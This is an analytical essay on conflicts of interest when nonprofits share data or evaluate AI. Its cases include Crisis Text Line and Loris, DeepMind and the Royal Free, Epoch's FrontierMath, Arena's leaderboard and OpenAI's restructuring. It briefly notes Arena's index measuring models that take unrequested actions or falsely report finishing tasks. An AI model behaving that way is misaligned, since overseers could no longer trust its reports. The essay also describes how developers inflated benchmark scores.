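The investors held preferred shares, which usually get paid first, so the ordinary shares were probably worth less than the last column suggests. But a few million dollars is far more than $53, the value at which the charity's accounts still listed the stake two years later. The shares had cost $53, and recording them at cost is normal accounting, but it meant that a donor reading the accounts could not tell what the charity had received for its data.

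By the end of 2019, the charity had lost its majority stake in Loris, and with it control of the company, according to Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements* (2022). It still had the right to a seat on the company's board. When Loris asked Lublin to leave that board, the charity chose not to send anyone else, according to *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) by danah boyd, a technology researcher who was a founding member of the charity's board and chaired it for part of 2020.

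People who texted the charity received a link to terms of service that allowed it to share data. The board knew the link did little to inform them, since boyd had advised everyone to assume that nobody would read the terms. The charity also had a data ethics committee of outside academics, who vetted researchers' requests for the same conversations. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) reports that the charity apparently did not consult the committee about Loris. Yet when criticized, the charity defended itself by citing a paper on ethical data sharing that committee members had co-written.

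In June 2020, staff brought the board serious complaints about how the charity was run. Data practices were among the lesser complaints. The board changed the leadership, commissioned audits and froze the Loris agreement, but waited until 2022 to decide whether to end it. Timothy Reierson, then a volunteer, objected in an open letter in August 2021. His petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to stop monetizing conversations as data*, links to a reply in which, he says, boyd told him that the board had already considered the issue and that his actions could cause harm.

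Politico published the story on 28 January 2022. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, demanded that the sharing stop. On 31 January Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the arrangement. Trujillo (2025) reports in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that Loris had received no data since early 2020, so the publicity ended a contract that was already dormant. It also led the charity to require Loris to return or delete the old data, which would have been impossible if the charity had published the data.

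### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

A British regulator ruled on a similar transfer. The Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, agreed in 2015 to give Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The records identified the patients, most of whom did not have the condition and did not know about the project. New Scientist revealed the extent of the transfer in April 2016.

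The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. The trust had argued that it was using the records for the patients' direct care, and so could rely on their implied consent. The regulator found that DeepMind had used them to test the app, and that patients would not reasonably have expected this. It required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit, but did not impose a fine or stop the project.

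The ruling was against the hospital, because it was legally responsible for the records and DeepMind was processing them for it. A patient later tried to sue Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected, but the courts threw out the claim, most recently in December 2024, because they thought the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim to cover them all. So even in this case, DeepMind faced no penalty.

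### Who managed to change anything

In both American cases, people inside the organisation objected before the press did, with little effect. When reporters published the same objections, the organisation acted within days. But the reporters depended on those insiders and could only embarrass the organisation. Embarrassment worked on Crisis Text Line, which depends on trust and was getting nothing from Loris. The hospital had an eight-year contract and a stake to protect, and it changed its rules for everyone except Paige.

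Patients and texters themselves had almost no influence because they did not know about the deals. The NYS Science and Technology Law Center quotes Steven Petrow, a columnist and former patient, who read the news and wondered, "Are the slides of my cancer among them?"

The two boards had the power to stop the deals and knew the terms before anyone else. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, four board members had money in Paige. They had to stay out of decisions about it, but the other members were still judging a deal that would enrich their colleagues. At Crisis Text Line, the chief executive, who would own part of Loris, proposed the deal with the company. The board debated the proposal and rejected a plan to give Loris full access to the charity's systems, then approved the rest.

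New York's attorney general supervises both charities and took no public action over either deal. In March 2022, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Crisis Text Line, but the commission seldom has authority over charities and has announced no case. Memorial Sloan Kettering had to list its deal on a tax form that would not become public until the following year. The British regulator ruled about 14 months after the first press report. It was far slower than the American press, but it could demand documents and decide whether the hospital had broken the law.

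### "The data were anonymous"

Both American organisations said that they had removed the identifying details. Doing so protects patients, and it also takes the data outside US rules on research with human subjects, which do not cover data from which a researcher cannot readily identify anyone. The hospital therefore did not need the patients' consent under those rules. The British regulator had a case partly because the Royal Free had sent identifiable records. If a nonprofit anonymises its data well, it removes much of the privacy risk and also most of the outside scrutiny.

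Scrubbing is also imperfect, because somebody in a crisis may describe a family, a school and an injury in enough detail for a friend to recognise them. So boyd never relied on scrubbing alone and also had researchers sign contracts that forbade them to identify anyone. Loris had a similar agreement, and nobody has shown that the company identified a texter.

Most of the critics objected to the commercial use of the data rather than to how well it was anonymised. The privacy group EPIC (2022) had supported academic research on the charity's data, but said that commercial use crossed an ethical line "regardless of how the data is processed and scrubbed". Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the ethics committee's paper, thinks the charity's main mistake was to promise never to share data commercially and then break that promise. Removing names does not undo the broken promise or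 answer the pathologists' question about who should profit. I think the anonymity defence answers the charge that these organisations exposed people, but not the charge that they used people's data for a purpose those people had not agreed to.

### "The income served the mission"

Crisis Text Line had reason to worry about money when it approved Loris. In 2017 it spent $10.8 million and recorded only $2.6 million in new contributions, though the year looks worse than it was because the charity had already booked several large multi-year gifts. Insurers and others wanted its data, but the board refused to sell. Shares in a company the charity had helped create must have seemed a gentler way to raise funds. boyd voted for Loris for a different reason, hoping that fewer people would need a crisis line if more learned to calm a conversation.

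Little came of either hope. Trujillo, now the charity's chief executive, writes that the charity did not gain financially from the relationship. Donations reached $49 million in 2020, although one donor supplied 62 percent of that year's income. boyd now says the vote was a mistake.

Memorial Sloan Kettering promised to put any revenue from its Paige stake into research, with special consideration for the pathology department. In August 2025 the health data company Tempus bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in stock (Tempus, 2025). If the hospital still owned nine percent and all shares received the same price, its stake brought in about $7.3 million, or roughly 29 cents for each slide in the archive, though later funding rounds had probably reduced its share. ProPublica reported that the hospital's 8.45 percent of another spinout, the drug company Y-mAbs, was worth $73 million soon after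 that company went public in 2018. Because the value of shares is so uncertain, a hospital that wants dependable income for research could ask for a fee as well.

### The safeguards that followed

Conflict rules changed the most. In January 2019 the hospital's board barred its members from investing in start-ups that the hospital had helped to found, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Sloan Kettering bars top executives from pharma boards*. Employees who represent the hospital on a company's board must now give the hospital any shares they receive for doing so. Raskin, who oversaw the hospital's ventures, had to hand over nearly $1.4 million of his holdings in Y-mAbs. Researchers whose discoveries lead to new drugs can still take a stake. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center pointed out that insiders could also get around the rules by resigning to collect a large payout, or by taking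 payment from a venture capital firm instead of the start-up.

These rules would have prevented Selby's shareholding and the other board members' investments, but they do not determine the price of a dataset. An independent valuation or competing bids would have helped set one, though the hospital's announced changes included neither.

On consent, Crisis Text Line published separate terms for volunteers in October 2022, and since 2023 an ethics board has overseen its in-house research. Texters can have their conversations deleted by sending DELETE. But the charity's assurance about commercial use is narrower than the one it removed in 2017. Trujillo writes that the charity "does not and has never monetized personally identifiable information". It could have said the same while sharing data with Loris, because it had removed identifying details from the transcripts. Reierson wanted a code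 of ethics that prohibits commercial use outright.

Limits on exclusivity have received the least attention. Paige's licence had two, the eight-year term and an exception for slides from federally funded research. Neither kept the data with the company the hospital had chosen. Tempus acquired a dataset of almost 7 million digitised slides, which Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* describes as licensed from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Tempus plans to build a much larger cancer model. A hospital can reserve the right to approve any new owner, which would let it renegotiate the price and the permitted uses. Tempus did not announce whether Memorial Sloan Kettering had this right, or how long Tempus would have access to the slides. February 2026 marked eight years since Paige's launch, but Paige had already trained a model on more than a million slides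 by then.

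## What changes when AI evaluators take company money, become companies or lose staff to them?

An evaluator measures what AI models can do, and its scores are useful only if people believe it has no reason to favour anyone. Customers choose between models partly by these scores, so a company gains from a high score whether or not its model deserves it. Governments also use the scores to judge how soon dangerous abilities might arrive. Memorial Sloan Kettering could license its slides and still treat cancer as well as before, but an evaluator that takes money from the companies it measures may make its scores, the only thing it produces, less useful.

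Outsiders also struggle to check an evaluator's work. Public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they were trained on the answers. Evaluators therefore keep many of their questions secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of their process, including leaderboards where the public votes and companies that write their own tests. People who rely on these evaluators are in much the same position as Hansmann's nursing-home families. People who run AI benchmarks need no licence, whereas financial auditors, who also take money from the companies they check, need one and answer to a regulator.

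### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which take a specialist hours or days to solve, and signed agreements to keep them secret. The leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of just over 25 percent, Fortune (2025) reported. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper, the first public sign that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

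In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians had not known who was paying and that most people assumed only Epoch would hold the answers. Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50, which it would not receive. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

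Epoch gave two slightly different but compatible explanations for its silence. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised under the LessWrong post and said the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from revealing who had funded the work. In its later statement, Epoch said it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, without saying which, but it didn't tell the rest, and the contract doesn't excuse that.

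It is harder to say whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied using them to guide o3's development. But several commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it has the answers, it can run every experimental model against the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. A competitor without the answers would have to ask Epoch to grade each attempt.

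When Besiroglu cited the holdout set as a safeguard, Epoch's lead mathematician was telling Reddit users that the team was still writing it. He thought o3's 25 percent score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet. The economist Paul Romer wanted o3 tested on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he complained that Epoch's statement ruled this out, because OpenAI would receive the text of the holdout problems too.

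Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI had demonstrated a different version in December, using more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

Better evidence came from Tier 4, a later and harder set of 48 problems. OpenAI has 28 of them with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20 problems and their solutions, which meets Romer's objection. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20. So it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 11 percent of those it had. The numbers are small, but if OpenAI had tuned the model to the problems it had, we would expect the model to do better on those than on the held-out ones.

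Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected or removed 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026 because of errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. OpenAI could look up the answers to its share of the problems and dispute them, but its competitors saw only their scores.

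Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page, and promises to tell contributors about any industry sponsor before they start. It also publishes a list of its funders and clients, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list gives amounts for donations but not for commercial work. For each partnership, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it will then have more money when its work matters most. A charity that measures AI companies therefore profits when they do well, though the investment may be sound financial planning. The nondistribution constraint doesn't prevent this, because no insider receives the gains.

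Donations make it easier for Epoch to turn a client down. Its largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. By comparison, a LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch's job adverts that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has a stricter rule and has said that it accepts free model access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for evaluating their models.

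### From Epoch to Mechanize

Three months after his apology, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to found Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that AI developers can use to automate jobs. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the angry reaction to Mechanize's stated goal, the "full automation of all work".

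Measuring AI involves some of the same work as training it. A good benchmark consists of difficult tasks and a program that marks the answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs both. People who have learned to write tests that models fail therefore have a skill that AI developers will pay for, and evaluators pay for them to learn it.

Some critics in the effective altruism community, which had supplied much of Epoch's money, said that Mechanize's founders had used charitable funds to develop a start-up idea. Coefficient Giving had given Epoch about $13.3 million before the month Mechanize launched. Others asked for evidence that any of that money had gone towards Mechanize. One critic answered that the founders had done related research at Epoch, but conceded that it would be too strong to say they had built the company while working there. According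 to a second-hand account, an early investor had persuaded the three founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for what they wanted to do. This suggests that they had the idea before they had the company, as most founders do.

A legal case would require showing that the founders used Epoch's property or paid time to build Mechanize. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have felt cheated, since it gave Epoch another $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched, and its October 2026 grant exceeded everything it had given Epoch before 2026. Donors paid for public understanding of AI and received it. They also paid to train the founders of a company that some of them thought harmful, which a grant agreement can do little to prevent.

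### Arena sells to the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard combines the votes into a score for each model.

In April 2025 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena announced that they were starting a company, LMArena, to run the leaderboard. The company promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", and argued that neutrality was essential to its business. The founders did not yet know how it would make money, except that AI companies wanted evaluation services. In May it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages money for the University of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind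 Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). The university therefore has a financial interest in the company that took over a leaderboard built by its own researchers.

The company began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. It renamed itself Arena in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's annualized revenue was $100 million by June that year, all from that service. Customers pay for what they use, with no continuing commitment, so a large developer that dislikes its ranking can buy less.

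In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The lead investors were Lightspeed, which also has a large investment in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI. Arena announced an Alignment Index at the same time, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The index measures, among other things, how often models do things nobody asked for or falsely report finishing a task. Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use. OpenAI's models took the top places in the first ranking and Anthropic's best came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Nobody has produced evidence that customers or investors influenced that order, and the two lead investors would have wanted different winners. But to learn how safe a model is, buyers now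 depend on a company that sells services to the model's developer.

Arena argues that it would lose its business if people stopped trusting it. Credit rating agencies said the same before 2008 and still gave top ratings to mortgage securities that failed. Reputation is a stronger check on Arena in one respect, because Arena publishes a lot of its data and other people can test its claims.

Not every evaluator has moved in this direction. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. The group behind it had been running a prize contest and set up a nonprofit foundation in January 2025.

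### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

The most thorough test of Arena's neutrality appeared in April 2025, before Arena had any paying customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also ran a crawler on the site from January to March 2025, recording 5,800 contests and the anonymous models' replies when asked about their identity. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because Cohere's own model seemed to appear too rarely.

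The crawler found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models in the month before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. It found none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped, so Meta could enter many and show only the best. Google and OpenAI models also appeared in so many contests that each company received about a fifth of all the data. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7 percent.

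Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many models as capacity allowed, and that large labs entered more because they made more. It also said that open models had 40.9 percent of the contests, not 8.8 percent as the researchers claimed. The figures differ mainly because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

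They disagree much more about how far a company can raise its score by testing many versions. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Suppose a company tests several versions of equal average quality, and their measured scores vary around that average. The best score will usually be above the average, and the expected gap grows with the number of versions tested. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The last two columns below follow from these formulas.

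| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Chance of beating a model of average quality | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 | 64% | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, description of the simulation | 20 | About 50 | 57% | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 | 52% | 5 points |

The dispute is therefore about how much the versions differ. Arena assumed that the models were identical, so their scores would differ only because of luck in the voting, which evens out as votes accumulate. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objected that the researchers had picked the variance themselves and had not used the Bradley–Terry model. The paper now describes a simulation that does use it, which is probably why it contains two estimates.

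Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, which suggests that companies can gain more than 11 points.

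Arena's best reply is that if one version really is better, helping a developer find it is good. That holds only if the developer then releases that version, and Meta didn't. Its Llama 4 entry, which reached second place, was a special version tuned to please voters. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. When Arena added the version Meta had released publicly, it ranked about 30 places lower.

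Training on Arena's data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish how human voters would respond. The result is still worrying because the developers whose models appear in the most contests also collect the most of this data, which volunteers supply for free.

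Arena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the new model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Google's 10 versions would not have triggered the label. Arena did not agree to the researchers' main request, that it publish every score. Willison thought the organisers' first response had missed this point, because publishing the hidden scores would also show the public how well each company was doing. When Arena started selling its analyses that September, its most obvious customers were the developers that had tested the most unreleased models.

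### Researchers who move to industry

The departures from Epoch to Mechanize and from Ai2 to Microsoft are part of a much larger movement of AI researchers into industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold over roughly the same period.

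*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced researchers' careers through the affiliations on their published papers. It found that highly cited researchers were more likely to leave for companies, as were those in deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Compared with similar researchers who stayed, those who moved gained citations at first, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry. One explanation is that companies let them publish less of their best work.

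Research topics change as well. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that companies' papers covered a narrower range of subjects than universities' and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing. Companies did less work on other methods, health applications, and the ethical and social effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that when AI professors left a university, its students later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money.

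These studies don't measure safety. A researcher who stops publishing may have stopped working on risks or may be testing an unreleased model full time, and the paper count would be the same in either case. Most of the data end before 2021, when few companies had large safety teams. The studies support a narrower worry, that fewer experts remain outside the companies to check the companies' claims about their models.

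### Staff as a check, and how to silence them

Employees can partly make up for this, because they see things that outside evaluators don't. They can complain internally, go to a regulator or the press, sign an open letter, or resign and explain why. They can give information to a body that can act on it, but they are not a forum in Bovens's sense, because a company does not have to explain itself to them.

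OpenAI's exit agreements made it considerably harder for former employees to act as a check on the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, or be unable to sell them. For many employees these shares were worth far more than their savings. The agreement had no time limit, so it could keep a former employee quiet about risks that emerged years later.

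Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the promises and released most people from them. That July, Anthropic acknowledged putting similar terms in some severance agreements and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. A threat can work without being carried out, so OpenAI's never having taken back shares shows little about how many people kept quiet.

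In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements to suppress concerns about risk and to let staff report them anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The following month, other whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

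A 2025 California law addresses part of this by protecting employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Engineers on other teams get less protection, and the law does not cover outside evaluators like Epoch.

Equity can also influence people who have signed nothing. Someone whose shares will be worth more after the next product launch has a reason to hope the safety tests go well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares and had a lot of money at stake, though they may also have thought the board was wrong.

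### Whether safety-minded staff do more good inside

Many people who worry about AI risk take jobs at these companies, and there are good reasons to. An insider can test a model before release and change how the company trains it. In 2017, researchers concerned with safety at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. It made chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce abuse. A charity with Epoch's budget could have published the idea but could not have applied it to the largest models.

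The same technique helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought more money and competition into the field. Safety staff can also make a company look more careful than it is, so the benefit depends on whether the company gives them any power over its decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, said the team had been "struggling for compute", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike could object and leave, but only the nonprofit's board had the authority to overrule the company's management.

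## How did OpenAI go from a charity to a company controlled by one?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has overseen management in three ways. From 2015 it ran a research lab directly. From 2019 it managed a for-profit company that did the research, and since October 2025 it has appointed the directors of a public benefit corporation. Between 2019 and 2025, the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back, then proposed to give up control. OpenAI gave much the same reason for each change of structure, which was that it needed more money than the old structure could raise.

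### A charity that chose its own directors

OpenAI (2015) explained in its first announcement that the founders chose a nonprofit because a lab "free from financial obligations" could focus on benefiting people. Backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI received only a fraction of that in donations.

OpenAI's founding documents, which the charity filed with California's attorney general as attachments to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave the board complete control. The directors were the charity's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, so no donor or employee could vote anyone off the board. The certificate of incorporation also dedicated the charity's property irrevocably to its purposes. The main outside check was therefore the attorneys general of Delaware, where the founders had incorporated OpenAI, and California, where it operated.

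### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by 2019 it expected building AGI to cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and offer staff something like start-up shares.

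The board kept control because the nonprofit wholly owned a small company that managed the new business. Through that company, the board could still make any management decision. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI (2019) also promised that only a minority of directors would hold stakes in the business, and that those who did would not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

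The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the company. OpenAI's lawyers said in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the nonprofit had received fair value in return, as a capped stake based on an independent valuation. The nonprofit was also entitled to whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps.

For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most:

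$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

| Total return on the $10 million stake | Investor keeps, with the cap | Nonprofit gets | Investor keeps, without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |

Very few investments return a hundredfold, and TechCrunch wrote at the time that some people thought the returns "limited" in name only. But the 100-times cap applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of that round and that later investors would have different caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, OpenAI negotiated these caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". With a cap of six times, for example, a $10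 million investment could return at most $60 million, which a successful technology company can achieve without building AGI.

### The board dismisses Altman, briefly

In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman as directors, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. In one, he allegedly claimed that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

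Altman returned within days, with help from Microsoft and a revolt by the staff. OpenAI's lawyers later called it an "outrageous claim" that employees had supported him for the money. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but it had no practical way to make the dismissal last because the staff, whatever their motives, were ready to leave with him, and the board could not run the lab without them.

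The board's formal powers stayed the same, but its membership changed. Of the five outside directors OpenAI named in 2019, only Adam D'Angelo was still on the board at the time of the recapitalization. In the months after the crisis, OpenAI added five independent directors, adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

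The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since November 2023. Investors, however, seem to have worried that the charity had too much control, because its board had dismissed the head of the company without consulting them. Obsolete writes that they reportedly began to demand an end to that control.

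### The plan to give up control

OpenAI's next two funding rounds came with deadlines. According to Obsolete, the company stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion round if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. Investors in an earlier $6.6 billion round might be able to reclaim their money with interest if it had not done so by October 2026.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors putting in large sums needed ordinary shares. It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction OpenAI had designed into the structure in 2019.

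Former staff were among the first to object. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" and feared that a well-funded charity alongside the PBC would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, saying that nonprofit control had been central to the mission and had drawn many of them to the company. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its Charter, its public statement of principles, as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff.

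The same month, a group of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former employees published an open letter to the two attorneys general. The group, Not For Private Gain (2025), quoted Altman's testimony to Congress from May 2023. Altman had said that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and had listed five safeguards:

- The nonprofit fully controlled the company.
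- Directors had a legal duty to the mission.
- Most directors were independent and held no equity.
- Investors' and employees' profits were capped.
- The nonprofit would govern any AGI.

The group asked why safeguards Altman considered important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. It also pointed out that the attorneys general could act for the public only because a charity was in charge. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders could enforce the mission, and most of them would want more profit.

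Other critics focused on price. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, well above the $30 billion or so that press reports had suggested for its stake. OpenAI dismissed the offer as a competitor's ploy. One former employee told Obsolete that price was the wrong question, and compared it to asking how much a charity created to make sure nuclear technology benefited humanity should have accepted in 1943 for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project.

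But as Chan Loui had said, the nonprofit also needed investment to pursue its purpose, so the dispute depended on whether OpenAI had to choose between keeping the nonprofit in control and raising capital.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said OpenAI made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gave the two offices more of the credit, saying OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

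The company would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers made the company's fullest case in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. They said many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it did not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. They denied that OpenAI was converting a charity into a business, and compared it to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser.

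That is a good argument for ordinary shares but a much weaker one for the original plan to end nonprofit control. Altman told reporters that the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment with the nonprofit still in charge. So OpenAI probably did not need to end nonprofit control to raise the money.

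It is less clear whether OpenAI had to lift the caps. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the economist Luigi Zingales argues that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really limit fundraising. This is convincing for the first investors, but a single-digit cap could easily deter later ones.

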